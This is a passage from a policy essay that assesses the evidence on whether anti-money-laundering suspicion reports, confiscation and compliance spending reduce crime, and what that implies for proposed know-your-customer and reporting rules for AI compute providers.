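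In fiscal 2025, agencies nominated 37 prosecuted cases for FinCEN's awards for successful investigations. Investigators had reviewed 16,172 bank reports in those cases, or about 437 per case. Hardly any of those reports would have looked important alone. These are the best cases, chosen because the reports helped, so they show what is possible but are not typical.

The criminal branch of the US tax authority, which has published the most detailed figures, searched bank reports in 94 percent of its cases in fiscal 2025. The main subject appeared in a suspicion report in nearly 80 percent of its investigations, according to Accounting Today's *IRS-CI uses bank filings in nearly all investigations*. Neither figure shows that the reports changed an outcome, because tax investigators pursue people with unusual finances, whom banks would tend to report anyway. The 98 percent conviction rate that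 FinCEN quotes for cases with bank reports doesn't show this either, because federal prosecutors win nearly all their cases with or without such reports.

The share of investigations that began with a bank filing is quoted less often but is more persuasive. Of all the investigations the branch opened that year, 11.7 percent originated from a bank filing, and 89.3 percent of those from a suspicion report. So about one tax investigation in ten began with a bank's suspicion, and some would probably never have begun without it. Threshold reports started only about one in a hundred, although firms file more than four times as many of them. A suspicion report was therefore roughly 40 times as likely to start a case as a threshold report. Human judgement at the bank evidently adds something, even with so much defensive reporting.

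The FBI's figures can support either side of the debate over proportionality. In fiscal 2025, bank reports were linked to 47.6 percent of active investigations in its organised-crime drug programme and 38.8 percent in its complex financial crime programme, but to only 15.1 percent in international terrorism. Across the five programmes that FinCEN lists, about 20,000 suspicion reports named an FBI subject, which is a lot of leads but only about 0.4 percent of the 4.8 million reports filed that year. Other agencies use the reports too, and some reports will become relevant later.

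FinCEN also surveyed users of its data, and 91 percent of about 1,400 respondents found it valuable for detecting or deterring crime. FinCEN warned that response rates were low and that it had not checked whether the respondents were typical.

According to the UK government's *Economic Crime Plan 2 Outcomes Progress Report*, suspicion reports helped deny criminals £230.4 million in the financial year ending 2023, or 36 percent of the total. A separate count attributes £272.6 million to requests for consent alone. These requests are only some of the suspicion reports, yet their figure is larger, so the two counts must define "denied" differently. Neither count shows how much the police would have recovered without the reports.

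The defenders have shown that suspicion reports are useful to investigators, which the 4 percent and 10 percent figures had put in doubt, but not that investigators need 4.8 million of them a year. The necessity step of the proportionality test depends partly on whether banks filed the useful reports with some conviction or just in case, and the published figures do not separate the two. It is harder still to establish whether the reports reduce crime.

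### Why rare offenders produce mostly false alarms

Even a bank with no fear of fines would raise many false alarms, because very few of its customers are criminals. In an invented example, 1 in 10,000 of a bank's customers is guilty, and the bank's software flags 90 percent of the guilty and 2 percent of the innocent. By comparison, a compute provider in the same example has equally good software and 200 large customers, of whom 2 are of concern.

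| | Bank | Compute provider |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | 1,000,000 | 200 |
| Guilty or of concern | 100 | 2 |
| Correct alerts (90 percent) | 90 | 1.8 |
| False alerts (2 percent) | 19,998 | about 4 |
| Share of alerts that are right | 0.45% | 31% |

The same software is about 70 times more reliable in the second case, purely because the people it is looking for are less rare.

Human review can improve the accuracy of a bank's reports somewhat. If its analysts threw out 96 percent of the alerts, the rate in the Bank Policy Institute's survey, and never discarded a guilty customer, about 11 percent of the remaining reports would be right. A real team would do worse. Fines also weaken the bank's incentive to review alerts. Under Takáts's rule, if a filing costs $100, the bank should pass on every alert unreviewed once the expected fine exceeds about $22,000.

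The compute example looks good largely because it assumes that 1 large customer in 100 is of concern. Nobody knows the real rate. If it is 1 in 1,000, only about 4 percent of alerts are right. If it is 1 in 100 but the software flags 5 percent of innocent customers, 15 percent of alerts are right. Checking only the largest customers helps in every version because it keeps the number of alerts small enough to review properly.

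### The 2024 trigger for reporting AI training

The Commerce Department's 2024 draft cloud rule would have lost much of this advantage because its trigger for reports on foreign customers was loose. It would have required a report whenever a transaction "could result" in the training of a large AI model with capabilities that "could be used" in malicious cyber activity.

Suppose a Korean company rents several thousand chips from a provider for four months and says it is building a translation system. The rental could result in a large model, whatever the customer says, because the hardware is suitable. The model could be used in a cyberattack, because a model that translates well can also write convincing fraudulent emails in a dozen languages. Both are true even though the provider has learned nothing bad about the customer.

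For a bank, p is the chance that the customer is guilty, but under the draft rule a provider would have had to estimate the chance that the Commerce Department would later decide it should have reported. For a large foreign training run, that chance would have been high, however respectable the customer. Filing takes a few hours of staff time, so almost any realistic penalty for failing to report would have made filing sensible. Providers would have reported the Korean translators and a front for a foreign intelligence service in much the same terms, and the people reading the reports could not have told them apart.

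A bank's duty is also vague, but it at least depends on whether a transaction makes sense for that customer. A used-car dealer who behaves like other used-car dealers gives the bank no reason to file. The draft rule had no equivalent of normal behaviour, because it concerned what a model might be able to do rather than anything the customer had done. The British samples suggest that such a low threshold would cause similar problems. Reporters were confused about a test that required only a possibility, and about one report in seven failed to meet it.

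Commerce's partial answer was a plan to publish technical conditions defining the models it meant. Until it did, President Biden's order set a default of 10^26 FLOP. But a firm number would have turned the duty into a threshold report. The phrase "could be used" would then have added little except a reason to report smaller runs as a precaution.

There would also have been far fewer than 4.8 million reports. Few foreign customers rented enough compute in 2024 to train a large model, so even a provider that reported all of them would have filed few reports. The risk was that those reports would be uninformative, in which case they would waste less money than the banking system does but be no more useful.

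### Who would read the reports

Few crimes involve rented accelerators, so there would be very few cases to match a compute report against. The best defence of bank reports, that an old one may prove useful years later, is therefore weak for compute, at least for now.

Under the 2024 draft, the reports would have gone to the Commerce Department. Its export-control agents, who already investigate the smuggling of restricted chips to China, could have checked the customers named in reports against their cases. The department's AI Safety Institute, founded a few months before the draft, had staff who could understand a training run but no power to investigate anyone. Neither was set up to receive a report about an unfamiliar foreign developer, decide whether the model was dangerous and act on that decision. Egan and Heim had seen this problem in 2023 and proposed a new unit to do this work.

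A government does not need a steady flow of reports to check on suspects it already knows about. American law enforcement can have FinCEN ask financial institutions whether they hold accounts for particular people. In fiscal 2025, law enforcement made 1,065 such requests about 6,883 subjects, and the institutions returned 64,259 matches. Asking a few dozen compute providers would be much easier than asking nearly 14,000 financial institutions.

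Unprompted reports are useful only when they concern customers the government does not already suspect. Someone has to read each report soon after it arrives, know enough about AI to see what is odd about it, and have the authority to question the customer or stop the work. A handful of specialists could do this if there were only tens of reports a year, but a government that has not hired them has little reason to require the reports.

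## Whether anti-money-laundering rules reduce crime

Suspicion reports start some investigations and help with many more, but more investigations don't necessarily mean less fraud or drug dealing. Critics of AML rules therefore usually cite the interception rate, which is the share of criminal money that governments intercept. The best-known estimate is about a tenth of 1 percent. This estimate is less reliable than it looks, but any plausible correction would still leave it small. The rate also doesn't account for crimes that people never commit because the proceeds would be too hard to launder.

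### What the rules are for

*The Effectiveness of Anti-Money Laundering Policy* (Ferwerda, 2018) reports that policymakers, practitioners and prosecutors across the European Union gave many different answers about the aim of AML policy. Besides reducing money laundering, they mentioned reducing crime in general, fighting drug crime or tax evasion, confiscating criminals' assets and making sure that crime doesn't pay. Some named compliance with FATF's forty recommendations or with EU directives, although a country could comply with every recommendation without hindering any criminals.

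The rules can serve one of these aims and fail at another. By March 2023, the United States and its allies had blocked or frozen more than $58 billion belonging to sanctioned Russians, and Judge and Kashyap think the staff and systems that banks already had for AML checks probably helped. That is a considerable success if the aim is foreign policy, but it isn't evidence that the rules reduce fraud. Judge and Kashyap suggest measuring performance separately for law enforcement, corruption, terrorist finance and the integrity of the financial system. Levi suspects that the vagueness of the aims is part of the system's appeal, because people on the left and the right can support it for different reasons.

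Even if everyone agreed that the aim was to reduce laundering, the usual statistics would not show whether laundering had fallen. Ferwerda points out that a rise in suspicion reports could mean that there is more laundering, that banks are catching more of it and driving launderers away, or that laundering is unchanged and banks have become better at spotting it. Other statistics often show a different trend from the report counts. Ecorys' *Dutch Anti-Money Laundering policy*, a monitoring study for 2014 to 2016, found that reports had increased, criminal proceedings had stayed level and confiscations had risen substantially. Ecorys thought the Dutch authorities might be handling more cases through tax or administrative measures, but lacked the data to check.

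Less laundering would not necessarily mean less crime either. The theory behind the rules is that fewer people would commit crimes for profit if they could not hide, reinvest and safely spend the money. Levi mentions that the same amount of crime could instead continue with more criminals, because each could safely store only a modest sum. A drug market of the same size might be better or worse with many small dealers than with a few rich traffickers.

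### Where the 0.1 percent figure comes from

Most interception rates depend on an estimate by the UN drugs office. Pietschmann and Walker (2011), in *Estimating illicit financial flows resulting from drug trafficking*, combined many earlier studies and concluded that crime generated about $2.1 trillion in 2009, or 3.6 percent of world GDP. They estimated that criminals had about $1.6 trillion of this available to launder through the financial system, and that governments seized or froze "probably around 0.2%" of the money laundered that way. That would be roughly $3.2 billion.

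Europol's *Criminal Asset Recovery in the EU* (2016) gives a higher rate for Europe. Europol asked the national offices that trace criminal property how much their countries had taken between 2010 and 2014. It estimated that EU countries provisionally seized or froze €2.4 billion a year and finally confiscated €1.2 billion. An academic project had put the revenue of Europe's illicit markets at about €110 billion a year, so the countries confiscated about 1.1 percent of it.

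The most quoted critique is by Ronald Pol, a researcher who studies whether AML policy works. Pol (2020), in *Anti-money laundering: The world's least effective policy experiment?*, put the impact of the rules on criminal finances at less than 0.1 percent. The main steps, which Marginal Revolution's *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud* (2021) quotes, are short:

1. Criminals generate about $3 trillion a year. (This is about 3.6 percent of a world economy of $83 trillion.)
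2. The authorities recover about $3 billion a year.
3. $3 billion ÷ $3 trillion = 0.1 percent.
4. Banks and other businesses spend more than $300 billion a year on compliance, and $300 billion ÷ $3 billion = 100.

Compliance therefore costs at least a hundred times what the authorities recover. Pol adds that governments fine businesses another $8 billion a year under the same rules, which is more than they recover from criminals.

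Pol warns that the data are "poorly validated" and that inconsistent methods are common, so the findings "cannot be definitive". In an earlier article, *Uncomfortable truths?*, Pol called the interception rate only an "interim proxy" for effectiveness. Marginal Revolution, an economics blog, left out these warnings and argued for scrapping the main AML laws, whereas Pol wants to redesign the system.

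### How far the figure can move

Nobody knows how much money criminals make, as critics of the calculation often point out, but this uncertainty matters less than one might expect. The table applies Pietschmann and Walker's range of estimates to a world economy of $83 trillion and shows the interception rate if governments recover Pol's $3 billion, and if they recover ten times as much.

| Estimate of criminal proceeds | Share of world GDP | Amount | Rate if $3bn recovered | Rate if $30bn recovered |
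|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transnational organised crime only | 1.5% | $1.2 trillion | 0.24% | 2.4% |
| All crime, low estimate | 2.3% | $1.9 trillion | 0.16% | 1.6% |
| All crime, best estimate | 3.6% | $3.0 trillion | 0.10% | 1.0% |
| All crime, high estimate | 5.5% | $4.6 trillion | 0.07% | 0.7% |

Pol's estimate of $3 billion recovered is the weaker part of the calculation and is probably too low. EU countries seized about €8.2 billion across 2020 and 2021, or some $4.4 billion a year, according to OCCRP's *Europol*. The criminal branch of the US tax authority, quoted by Judge and Kashyap, attributes $7.7 billion in seizures over three years to cases in which a bank had filed a report on the main subject. Together, these seizures total about $7 billion a year. They came after the period Pol was writing about, and courts return some of what the police seize. But even if governments kept only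 half, as Europol estimated for Europe, they would have more than Pol's total for the whole world.

Europol's own estimate has a bigger problem. To estimate a total for the whole EU from the countries that answered, Europol calculated an average seizure per country, leaving out the highest and lowest figures each year. This is a sensible way to describe a typical country, but a poor way to estimate a total when one country seizes most of the money. In every year, a single office reported seizing more than Europol's estimate for the entire EU. The highest figure from one office was never below €4.4 billion and reached €9.1 billion in 2010.

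The omitted figures average €6.5 billion a year. Adding them back would raise the share of proceeds that EU countries seized from 2.2 percent to about 8 percent. Only 15 offices supplied any confiscation figures, so it is unclear how much of the extra money the courts finally confiscated. If they confiscated half of it, the confiscation rate would be about 4 percent, nearly four times the rate that critics and defenders both quote.

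Europol's choice of proceeds, by contrast, raises its rate. The €110 billion covers only certain illicit markets and equals 0.9 percent of the EU's GDP, a quarter of the 3.6 percent that Pietschmann and Walker estimated for all crime worldwide. If crime in Europe also generated 3.6 percent of GDP, the proceeds would be about €440 billion, and Europol's rate would fall from 1.1 percent to 0.27 percent. Much of the gap between Pol's rate and Europol's therefore comes from what each counts as criminal money, so it is weak evidence that European police do better than others.

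None of these rates isolates the effect of AML rules. The amount seized includes cash that police find in drug raids without any report from a bank. On the other hand, much criminal money never reaches a bank, and rules for banks cannot intercept cash that a dealer spends on rent and food. Pietschmann and Walker estimated that cocaine traffickers and dealers made gross profits of $84 billion in 2009 but had only $53 billion available to launder. Wholesale traffickers had 92 percent of their profits available, and street-level sellers had 46 percent.

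After all these corrections, the confiscation rate could be several times higher than Pol's figure of 0.1 percent, and for some countries it might reach a few percent. That figure is therefore unreliable, but confiscation would still take only a small share of criminal money.

### What an interception rate leaves out

Anti-money-laundering rules may work mainly by deterring crime, so a low interception rate does not by itself prove that they fail. Judge and Kashyap note that a system good enough to deter criminals would have little left to seize. An ineffective system could seize large sums simply because there was so much crime.

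The rules might also reduce crime by making laundering more expensive. What a criminal finally keeps depends on both confiscation and the launderer's fee:

money kept = proceeds × (1 − share confiscated) × (1 − laundering fee)

Suppose governments confiscate 0.1 percent of criminal proceeds and launderers charge 5 percent. A criminal then keeps about $94.90 of every $100. If tighter checks at banks drive the fee up to 15 percent, the criminal keeps about $84.90, which is more than a tenth less, even though the interception rate is still 0.1 percent. The higher fee works like a tax on crime. Some criminals might give up, while drug dealers with loyal customers might raise their prices instead.

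The fees in this example are invented, and good evidence on real fees would help settle the argument. Criminals have changed how they launder money. Burkhard Mühl, a senior Europol official, attributes the growth of underground money brokers partly to banks' success in keeping criminals out, according to i-aml's *Tackling Europe's underground laundering networks*. The brokers collect cash and move its value abroad through informal networks. OCCRP describes Chinese networks that match people who have cash in one country with people who want it in another, so that no cash has to cross a border.

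Mühl regards this shift as a success for the banks. Its effect on crime depends on what the brokers charge and how often the police catch them. If brokers are slower, more expensive or less trustworthy than banks, the rules have made crime less profitable. Otherwise, the rules have kept the banking system cleaner but barely inconvenienced the criminals. Mühl says Europol still has much to learn about how these networks operate.

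The interception rate also excludes money that governments recover without seizing it. In 2009 the US tax authority began offering reduced penalties to people who disclosed secret foreign accounts. More than 100,000 taxpayers came forward over the following years and paid over $11 billion in back taxes, interest and penalties. Judge and Kashyap take this as evidence both of the value of good financial transparency and of how much had previously escaped. The leak of the Panama Papers from a law firm that set up shell companies also led to the recovery of at least $1.36 billion in 24 jurisdictions. However, a leaker and journalists exposed that money after the AML system had missed it.

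Comparing the cost of compliance with the amount recovered leaves out other possible benefits, as judging speed cameras by their fines would. Ferwerda lists six possible benefits, which are confiscated proceeds, fines, less laundering, less of the underlying crime, less damage to the real economy and less risk for the financial sector. Pol's hundred-to-one ratio of costs to recoveries shows that confiscated money does not cover the cost of the system. The system would be worth its cost only if the less visible benefits were very large, which its defenders have not shown.

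Judge and Kashyap are more confident, writing that there is "no doubt" that the American system makes a difference in deterring crime. But most of their evidence concerns how often investigators use bank reports and how the system has helped with sanctions. They also cite the Justice Department's unit for recovering assets from corrupt foreign officials, which had recovered or helped to recover about $1.7 billion by the end of 2021. This evidence makes it likely that American investigators would do worse without the reports, but it does not show that the reports deterred anyone from committing a crime.

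### FATF's own grades

FATF sends assessors to each country to grade its technical compliance, meaning whether its laws match the forty recommendations. Since 2014, the assessors have also graded effectiveness by rating eleven "immediate outcomes" as high, substantial, moderate or low. These outcomes include understanding the country's risks, supervising banks, using financial intelligence, prosecuting launderers and confiscating their property.

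All of these are things that governments do, rather than reductions in fraud, drug dealing or corruption. Pol argues in *Anti-money laundering effectiveness* that FATF has labelled outputs and activities as outcomes, and so missed a chance to find out what the policies achieve. Michael Levi, Peter Reuter and Terence Halliday, academics who have studied FATF for years, reached a similar view in *Can the AML System Be Evaluated Without Better Data?* (2018). They wrote that social scientists understand an evaluation as examining "how well an intervention does in achieving its goals", and found that FATF's assessments bore little resemblance to that.

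In its 2016 assessment, FATF called the US system "well developed and robust" and gave it the highest grade for confiscation, even though criminals in the United States, as elsewhere, keep most of their money. FATF gave the system the lowest grade for transparency about who owns companies. It also criticised the lack of duties on investment advisers, lawyers, accountants, estate agents and others who could help to move criminal money.

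The Tax Justice Network, a campaign group, looked at many of the same facts and in 2022 ranked the United States as the world's leading supplier of financial secrecy. The two verdicts are compatible because American banks know a great deal about their customers' transactions, but American company law has made it easy to hide who those customers are. Judge and Kashyap suggest that outside groups can be more candid than FATF because countries' representatives at FATF are often deeply involved in the AML system themselves.

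Some activities that earn a good grade may even do harm. FATF praised American law enforcement partly for the number of laundering charges it brought. Judge and Kashyap cite research by the law professor Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who found that in the 1990s American prosecutors often added laundering charges to low-level drug cases, which led to much longer sentences. A count of charges does not distinguish such a case from the conviction of a banker who moved millions for a cartel.

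Worldwide, AML laws have improved much faster than their implementation. In its *Report on the State of Effectiveness and Compliance with the FATF Standards* (2022), FATF found that 76 percent of the countries it had assessed had satisfactory laws and regulations, up from 36 percent in 2012. It acknowledged that many countries still struggled to act effectively against the risks they faced. FATF's grades measure whether a government has the parts of an AML system in place, but not whether that system reduces crime.

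### Studies with a comparison group

A proper test of whether anti-money-laundering rules reduce crime would compare similar places with and without them. But almost every country now has such rules, and most large economies adopted them within a few years of one another. Researchers have therefore had to look for differences in how strict the rules are, when they took effect or where they apply.

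Ferwerda took the first approach in an earlier paper, *The Economics of Crime and Money Laundering* (2009), one of the few studies to use crime itself as the outcome. It assumes that criminals weigh the gains from crime against the chance of punishment, the cost of laundering and the risk of a laundering conviction. Using data from 17 countries, Ferwerda found that better AML policy was associated with less crime, and that cooperation between countries appeared to matter most.

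Defenders of the rules would hope for this result, but 17 countries are too few to establish it. A country with good AML policy probably also has honest courts, competent police and high incomes, and any of these could explain its lower crime. In *Money Laundering and Its Regulation* (2015), Alberto Chong and Florencio López-de-Silanes studied over 80 countries and found less laundering where the rules were tougher, particularly where the law required more disclosure. Other differences between countries could explain this finding too, and the study relies on indirect indicators of laundering because nobody can observe the real amount.

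Comparing places within one country avoids some of these problems. *Drug Money and Bank Lending* (2020), by Pablo Slutzky, Mauricio Villamizar-Villegas and Tomas Williams, compares Colombian municipalities that had a lot of drug trafficking with those that had little. After Colombia tightened its AML rules for banks in 2008, bank deposits fell in the high-trafficking areas relative to the others. The rules evidently changed where some people kept their money, an effect the harshest critics would not expect.

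The study found that banks that had relied on deposits from the trafficking areas then cut their lending elsewhere, including in places with little or no drug trade. Small firms that borrowed from those banks invested less, sold less and employed fewer people. The study did not show that trafficking declined. The money may have left the banks but stayed in the drug business, and some of the harm fell on firms with no connection to drugs.

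From 2016, FinCEN ordered title insurers in certain U.S. counties to identify the people behind companies that bought expensive homes without a mortgage. If criminals were hiding behind such companies, these purchases should have fallen in the counties with orders. Sean Hundtofte and Ville Rantala reported in *Anonymous Capital Flows and U.S. Housing Markets* (2018) that all-cash purchases by companies fell by about 70 percent.

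Later work casts doubt on this. In *The Impact of Beneficial Ownership Transparency on Illicit Purchases of U.S. Property* (2022), Matthew Collin, Florian Hollenbach and David Szakonyi compared counties with and without orders and found little sign that the orders had changed how companies bought homes. The two studies disagree so much that neither is a safe basis for judging AML rules in general. Even if the 70 percent fall was real, the buyers could have bought in a relative's name, taken out a small mortgage or chosen a county without an order.

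Several researchers have studied what happens when FATF puts a country on its grey list of places with weak controls. Their results also vary.

| Study | Data | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold, *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (2021) | 89 emerging and developing countries, 2000–2017 | Capital inflows fell by 7.6% of GDP on average |
| Matthew Collin, Samantha Cook and Kimmo Soramäki, *The Impact of Anti-Money Laundering Regulation on Payment Flows* (2016) | Payments between banks over the SWIFT network | Listed countries received up to 10% fewer payments, but sent as many as before |
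| Olga Balakina, Angelo D'Andrea and Donato Masciandaro, *Bank Secrecy in Offshore Centres and Capital Flows* (2017), on FATF's blacklist | 126 countries, 1996–2014 | No general effect on capital flows |

The first result in the table is very large for a poor country, which would explain why governments try so hard to get off the list. But it is not evidence of less crime, because inflows include factory investments, bank loans and share purchases, most of them lawful, and the studies cannot show how much of the missing money was criminal. If investors avoid a whole country because its bank supervisors are weak, its honest businesses lose too.

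The best evidence of how people who hide money respond to disclosure rules comes from tax policy, where the duties are similar. Between 2009 and 2013, tax havens signed many treaties promising to share bank account information on request. *The End of Bank Secrecy?* (Johannesen and Zucman, 2014) used the different dates of these treaties to estimate that when a haven signed one with another country, deposits held there by that country's residents fell by about 11 percent. Most of the money moved to havens that had no treaty with the depositor's country, rather than going home to be taxed.

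That study is more reliable than the work on crime rates because it measured its outcome in bank statistics and could compare many treaties. It supports the defenders' claim that people with money to hide respond to disclosure. It also shows how a rule can accomplish much less overall than it appears to in the places that adopt it. Counting only deposits in the havens with treaties would have made the policy look successful.

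### No effect, a small effect or an unmeasured one

People who say that AML rules don't work may mean that the rules have no effect on crime, that they have a small effect, or that nobody has measured the effect. The evidence for these three claims is very different.

The claim that the rules have no effect on crime is the hardest to defend. Some investigations begin with a bank's report, and convicting criminals makes it harder for them to commit more crimes. Deposits moved in Colombia, and criminals appear to have turned to underground brokers when banks became harder to use. The rules therefore probably reduce crime at least slightly. Pol's calculation does not show otherwise, because it measures only the money that governments confiscate.

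The claim that the rules have a small effect is well supported if "effect" means confiscation. Even if governments recovered ten times as much as Pol supposed, they would recover only 1 percent of estimated proceeds. The rules cannot plausibly reduce crime mainly by confiscating criminals' profits, although officials often name this as an aim.

The deterrent effect of AML rules has not been measured, and present data could miss even a large one. Pietschmann and Walker's best estimate of criminal proceeds was 3.6 percent of world GDP, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 2.7 to 4.4 percent. If AML rules had cut all criminal proceeds by a fifth, from 3.6 to about 2.9 percent, the new figure would still lie within that interval. Based on Pol's figure of $3 trillion in criminal proceeds, that cut would be worth $600 billion a year, two hundred times the amount recovered.

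Under the same uncertainty, researchers also could not tell if the rules deterred no crime at all. Defenders therefore cannot treat an unmeasured benefit as a probable one, particularly when governments have had thirty years to collect better data. When Ferwerda's project surveyed the 27 countries then in the EU, none could provide a figure for what its police, prosecutors and courts spent on fighting money laundering. Governments also missed chances to test the rules, for instance by introducing new duties in a few randomly chosen regions first and comparing crime there with crime elsewhere.

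The rules can probably pass the suitability step of the proportionality test if they need only contribute something to fighting crime, because the reports do help investigators. If the test requires evidence that each additional duty reduces crime further, that evidence is lacking.

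## What compliance costs

If anti-money-laundering rules reduce crime only a little, whether they do more good than harm depends heavily on their cost. Estimates for the United States alone range from about $1.5 billion to $59 billion a year. Most of the gap comes from differences in which costs people count and how they extrapolate a national total from a few responses.

### Surveys by vendors

The most frequently quoted totals come from LexisNexis, which sells software for screening bank customers. It put 2022 costs at $40.7 billion in the United States, the number Egan and Heim used, and $274.1 billion worldwide. A year later, LexisNexis Risk Solutions (2023) surveyed 1,181 compliance professionals and put the worldwide total at $206.1 billion, a quarter lower, even though nearly all the institutions reported rising costs. With the lower total, Pol's ratio of costs to recoveries would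 be about 70 to one instead of 100 to one.

Over the same year, the American figure rose 45 percent to $59 billion, according to Forrester Consulting's *True Cost Of Financial Crime Compliance* (2023), which LexisNexis commissioned. The report estimated $2 billion for Canada. Zerucha (2022), in *Financial crime compliance a $57B task*, reported a LexisNexis total of $56.7 billion for 2022. If that total covers both countries, Canada's share fell from $16 billion in 2022 to $2 billion a year later. Real spending does not fall that fast, so the methods or definitions have probably changed.

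Forrester questioned 160 people and used the number of financial institutions to calculate the total, so the result is very sensitive to the average cost per institution. If there were 10,000 institutions, overstating the average by $1 million would add $10 billion. LexisNexis also includes costs other than AML. Its 2018 American survey counted the cost of checking customers against sanctions lists, which banks must do under separate laws.

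The British figure is the hardest to believe. LexisNexis Risk Solutions (2024) surveyed 254 firms and put the cost of compliance in 2023 at £38.3 billion (roughly $48 billion). That would be nearly a quarter of the worldwide total for that year, though Britain has about 3 percent of the world economy. London's size as a financial centre can explain only part of the difference. LexisNexis sells compliance software, so it has little reason to question a high figure, though this doesn't show that it inflated its numbers on purpose.

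### Costs bank by bank

In 2020, GAO estimated what 11 American banks and credit unions each spent on compliance in 2018, counting staff time, software and outside firms for each duty. The totals ranged from about $14,000 to $21 million. On average, 29 percent went on customer checks, 28 percent on reports to the government, and 18 percent on running the compliance programme, which includes training, written procedures and independent audits.

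GAO's figures are more reliable than the vendors' but probably too low. GAO left out office space, computer depreciation, sanctions screening and fines. It also chose banks that had not faced formal AML enforcement in recent years, so it missed those that had to rebuild their systems after a penalty. GAO acknowledged that eleven banks are too few to represent the industry.

The breakdown also shows that suspicion reports cost far more than threshold reports. A threshold report cost about $7 and took 19 minutes. At that cost, the 20.9 million filed in 2023 came to around $146 million, and doubling the $10,000 threshold would have saved less than $100 million. A suspicion report cost $499 at one of the two largest banks and $1,325 at the other. If those costs were typical, 4.8 million suspicion reports would cost between $2.4 billion and $6.4 billion a year.

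Banks spent 83 percent of the cost of reporting suspicious activity on monitoring accounts and investigating alerts, and about 7 percent on completing and filing the form. One community bank reviewed about 7,000 alerts in a year, investigated 60 and filed nine reports.

This helps explain why estimates based on official paperwork figures are so low. Federal agencies must estimate how many hours it will take to comply with each of their rules. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, added up those hours for 13 AML requirements in 2016, priced them at $62 each and got $1.5 billion a year. An official estimate that covers only the time spent on a form leaves out most of the work needed to complete it. Heritage added $3.2 billion to $6.4 billion for training and implementation by assuming that 10 to 20 percent of America's compliance officers worked full-time on AML.

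| Estimate | What it covers | Who produced or paid for it | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| LexisNexis, 2022 | US financial institutions | Software vendor | $40.7 billion |
| Forrester Consulting, 2023 | Financial institutions in the US and Canada | Software vendor | $61 billion |
| Heritage, 2016 | 13 US requirements, from official hours | Think tank | $1.5 billion, or $4.7–7.9 billion with training and implementation |
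| Bank regulators, 2017 | US community banks | State and federal regulators | $1.2 billion |
| Bank Policy Institute, 2018 | 14 large US banks | Banks' trade association | Median of $600 million each for the largest |
| GAO, 2020 | 11 US banks, direct costs only | Congress's audit office | $14,000 to $21 million each |

A rough sum suggests that banks account for much less than $40 billion. The Bank Policy Institute's $600 million is the median for banks with at least $500 billion in assets. The United States had about half a dozen of those, so together they would have spent some $3.6 billion. Community banks add $1.2 billion. To reach $40.7 billion, the banks in between would have had to spend about $36 billion. But those with $50 billion to $200 billion in assets reported a median of only $24.8 million. At that level, it would take more than 1,400 such banks to spend $36 billion, and there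 are a few dozen.

A figure of $5 billion to $10 billion for American banks fits the detailed evidence much better than the vendors' totals do, even allowing for the AML costs of insurers, brokers and money transmitters and for differences in the surveys' years.

Even the 2023 totals predate the current attempt at reform, so newer figures would help. In April 2026, FinCEN proposed changes to AML programmes that it hopes will ultimately reduce the burden. It also asked for comments on how institutions might assess changes in the total resources they devote to these programmes.

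### What banks would spend anyway

The cost of a rule is the difference between what firms spend with it and what they would spend without it. None of these estimates measures that difference. Banks would do some customer checks and payment monitoring without the rule, because a bank that lends money wants to know who the borrower is, and a bank that refunds fraud victims has its own reasons to watch for odd payments.

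A reasonable guess from GAO's breakdown is that around half the spending exists only because of the law. Customer checks overlap most with ordinary business. Reports and compliance programmes, which together took 46 percent of the money, overlap much less, although some of the monitoring behind suspicion reports would also catch fraud.

Compliance costs are easier to measure when a duty is new. When American banks had to start identifying the owners of their company customers in 2018, the largest bank GAO studied spent an estimated $3.7 million preparing. It assigned two senior staff to the project for two years, updated its systems and trained about 4,000 people. A small credit union that opened one company account that year spent less than $100.

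Cloud firms already collect payment details and look for fraud, so counting a provider's entire identity-checking budget would overstate the cost of a compute rule.

### Why small firms pay more

GAO found that AML compliance took about 2 percent of operating expenses at each of the three smallest institutions and an average of 0.6 percent at the three largest. Some tasks cost nearly the same whatever the size of the bank. Every bank needs an independent audit, for example, and all but the two largest hired an outside firm, for about $14,000 on average. The next table shows how the audit's share of AML costs fell as bank size increased at four of the banks.

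| Bank's assets | Total AML cost | Share of operating expenses | Audit cost | Audit's share of AML cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $401–500 million | $92,021 | 0.4% | $14,765 | 16% |
| $501–600 million | $168,201 | 1.1% | $20,355 | 12% |
| $1.1–5 billion | $434,381 | 0.7% | $34,835 | 8% |
| $51–100 billion | $15 million | 0.7% | $600,000 | 4% |

Cost depends on more than size. The first two banks are similar in size, but the share of expenses that one spent on AML was nearly three times the other's. Software also affects cost. About every two weeks, FinCEN sends banks a list of suspects to look up. Ten of the banks used software and mostly needed an hour or less per list. A credit union with seven employees searched its records by hand, which took eight hours each time and accounted for about a third of its AML costs.

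For a firm with n customers, a fixed yearly cost F and a cost v for each check:

cost per customer = F/n + v

If the fixed costs of an identity-checking programme are $100,000 a year, a cloud provider with 1,000 customers pays $100 per customer and one with a million pays 10 cents, plus the cost of the checks themselves. A rule that covers every provider therefore helps the largest ones compete, which is a reason for caution when they support it. A rule limited to customers who rent thousands of chips would mostly spare small providers, since few of them could serve such a customer.

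### The dispute over the 2024 cloud rule

When the Commerce Department proposed identity checks for foreign cloud customers in January 2024, it estimated that the whole rule would cost between about $270,000 and $172 million a year. The range was this wide mainly because Commerce did not know how many firms the rule would cover. Its estimates ran from 25 to 1,837 firms, and the higher number included every telecoms reseller in the country, though Commerce thought most of them sold no cloud services.

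The Commerce Department assumed that each provider would open 100 to 1,000 accounts a year that fell under the rule. A manager costing $118 an hour, including overheads, would spend about 20 minutes on each account, at a cost of $39. For a provider opening 1,000 such accounts, that comes to 330 hours a year.

The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), a trade group for web hosts, data centres and cloud companies, called these figures vast underestimates. It cited a survey in which banks spent $500 to $4,500 on each customer review and took 31 to 210 days to finish one. It also reported one member's estimate that setting up a programme would take a smaller company at least a year of engineering work, costing upwards of $1 million.

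The banks GAO studied spent between $5 and $44 on each new account, and $15 on average, so Commerce's estimate of $39 per check is reasonable for an ordinary customer. But its estimate of 20 minutes per check is too low. The banks took about 30 minutes to open a personal account and more than an hour to open a business account. At the hourly wage Commerce assumes, an hour-long check on a company would cost $118.

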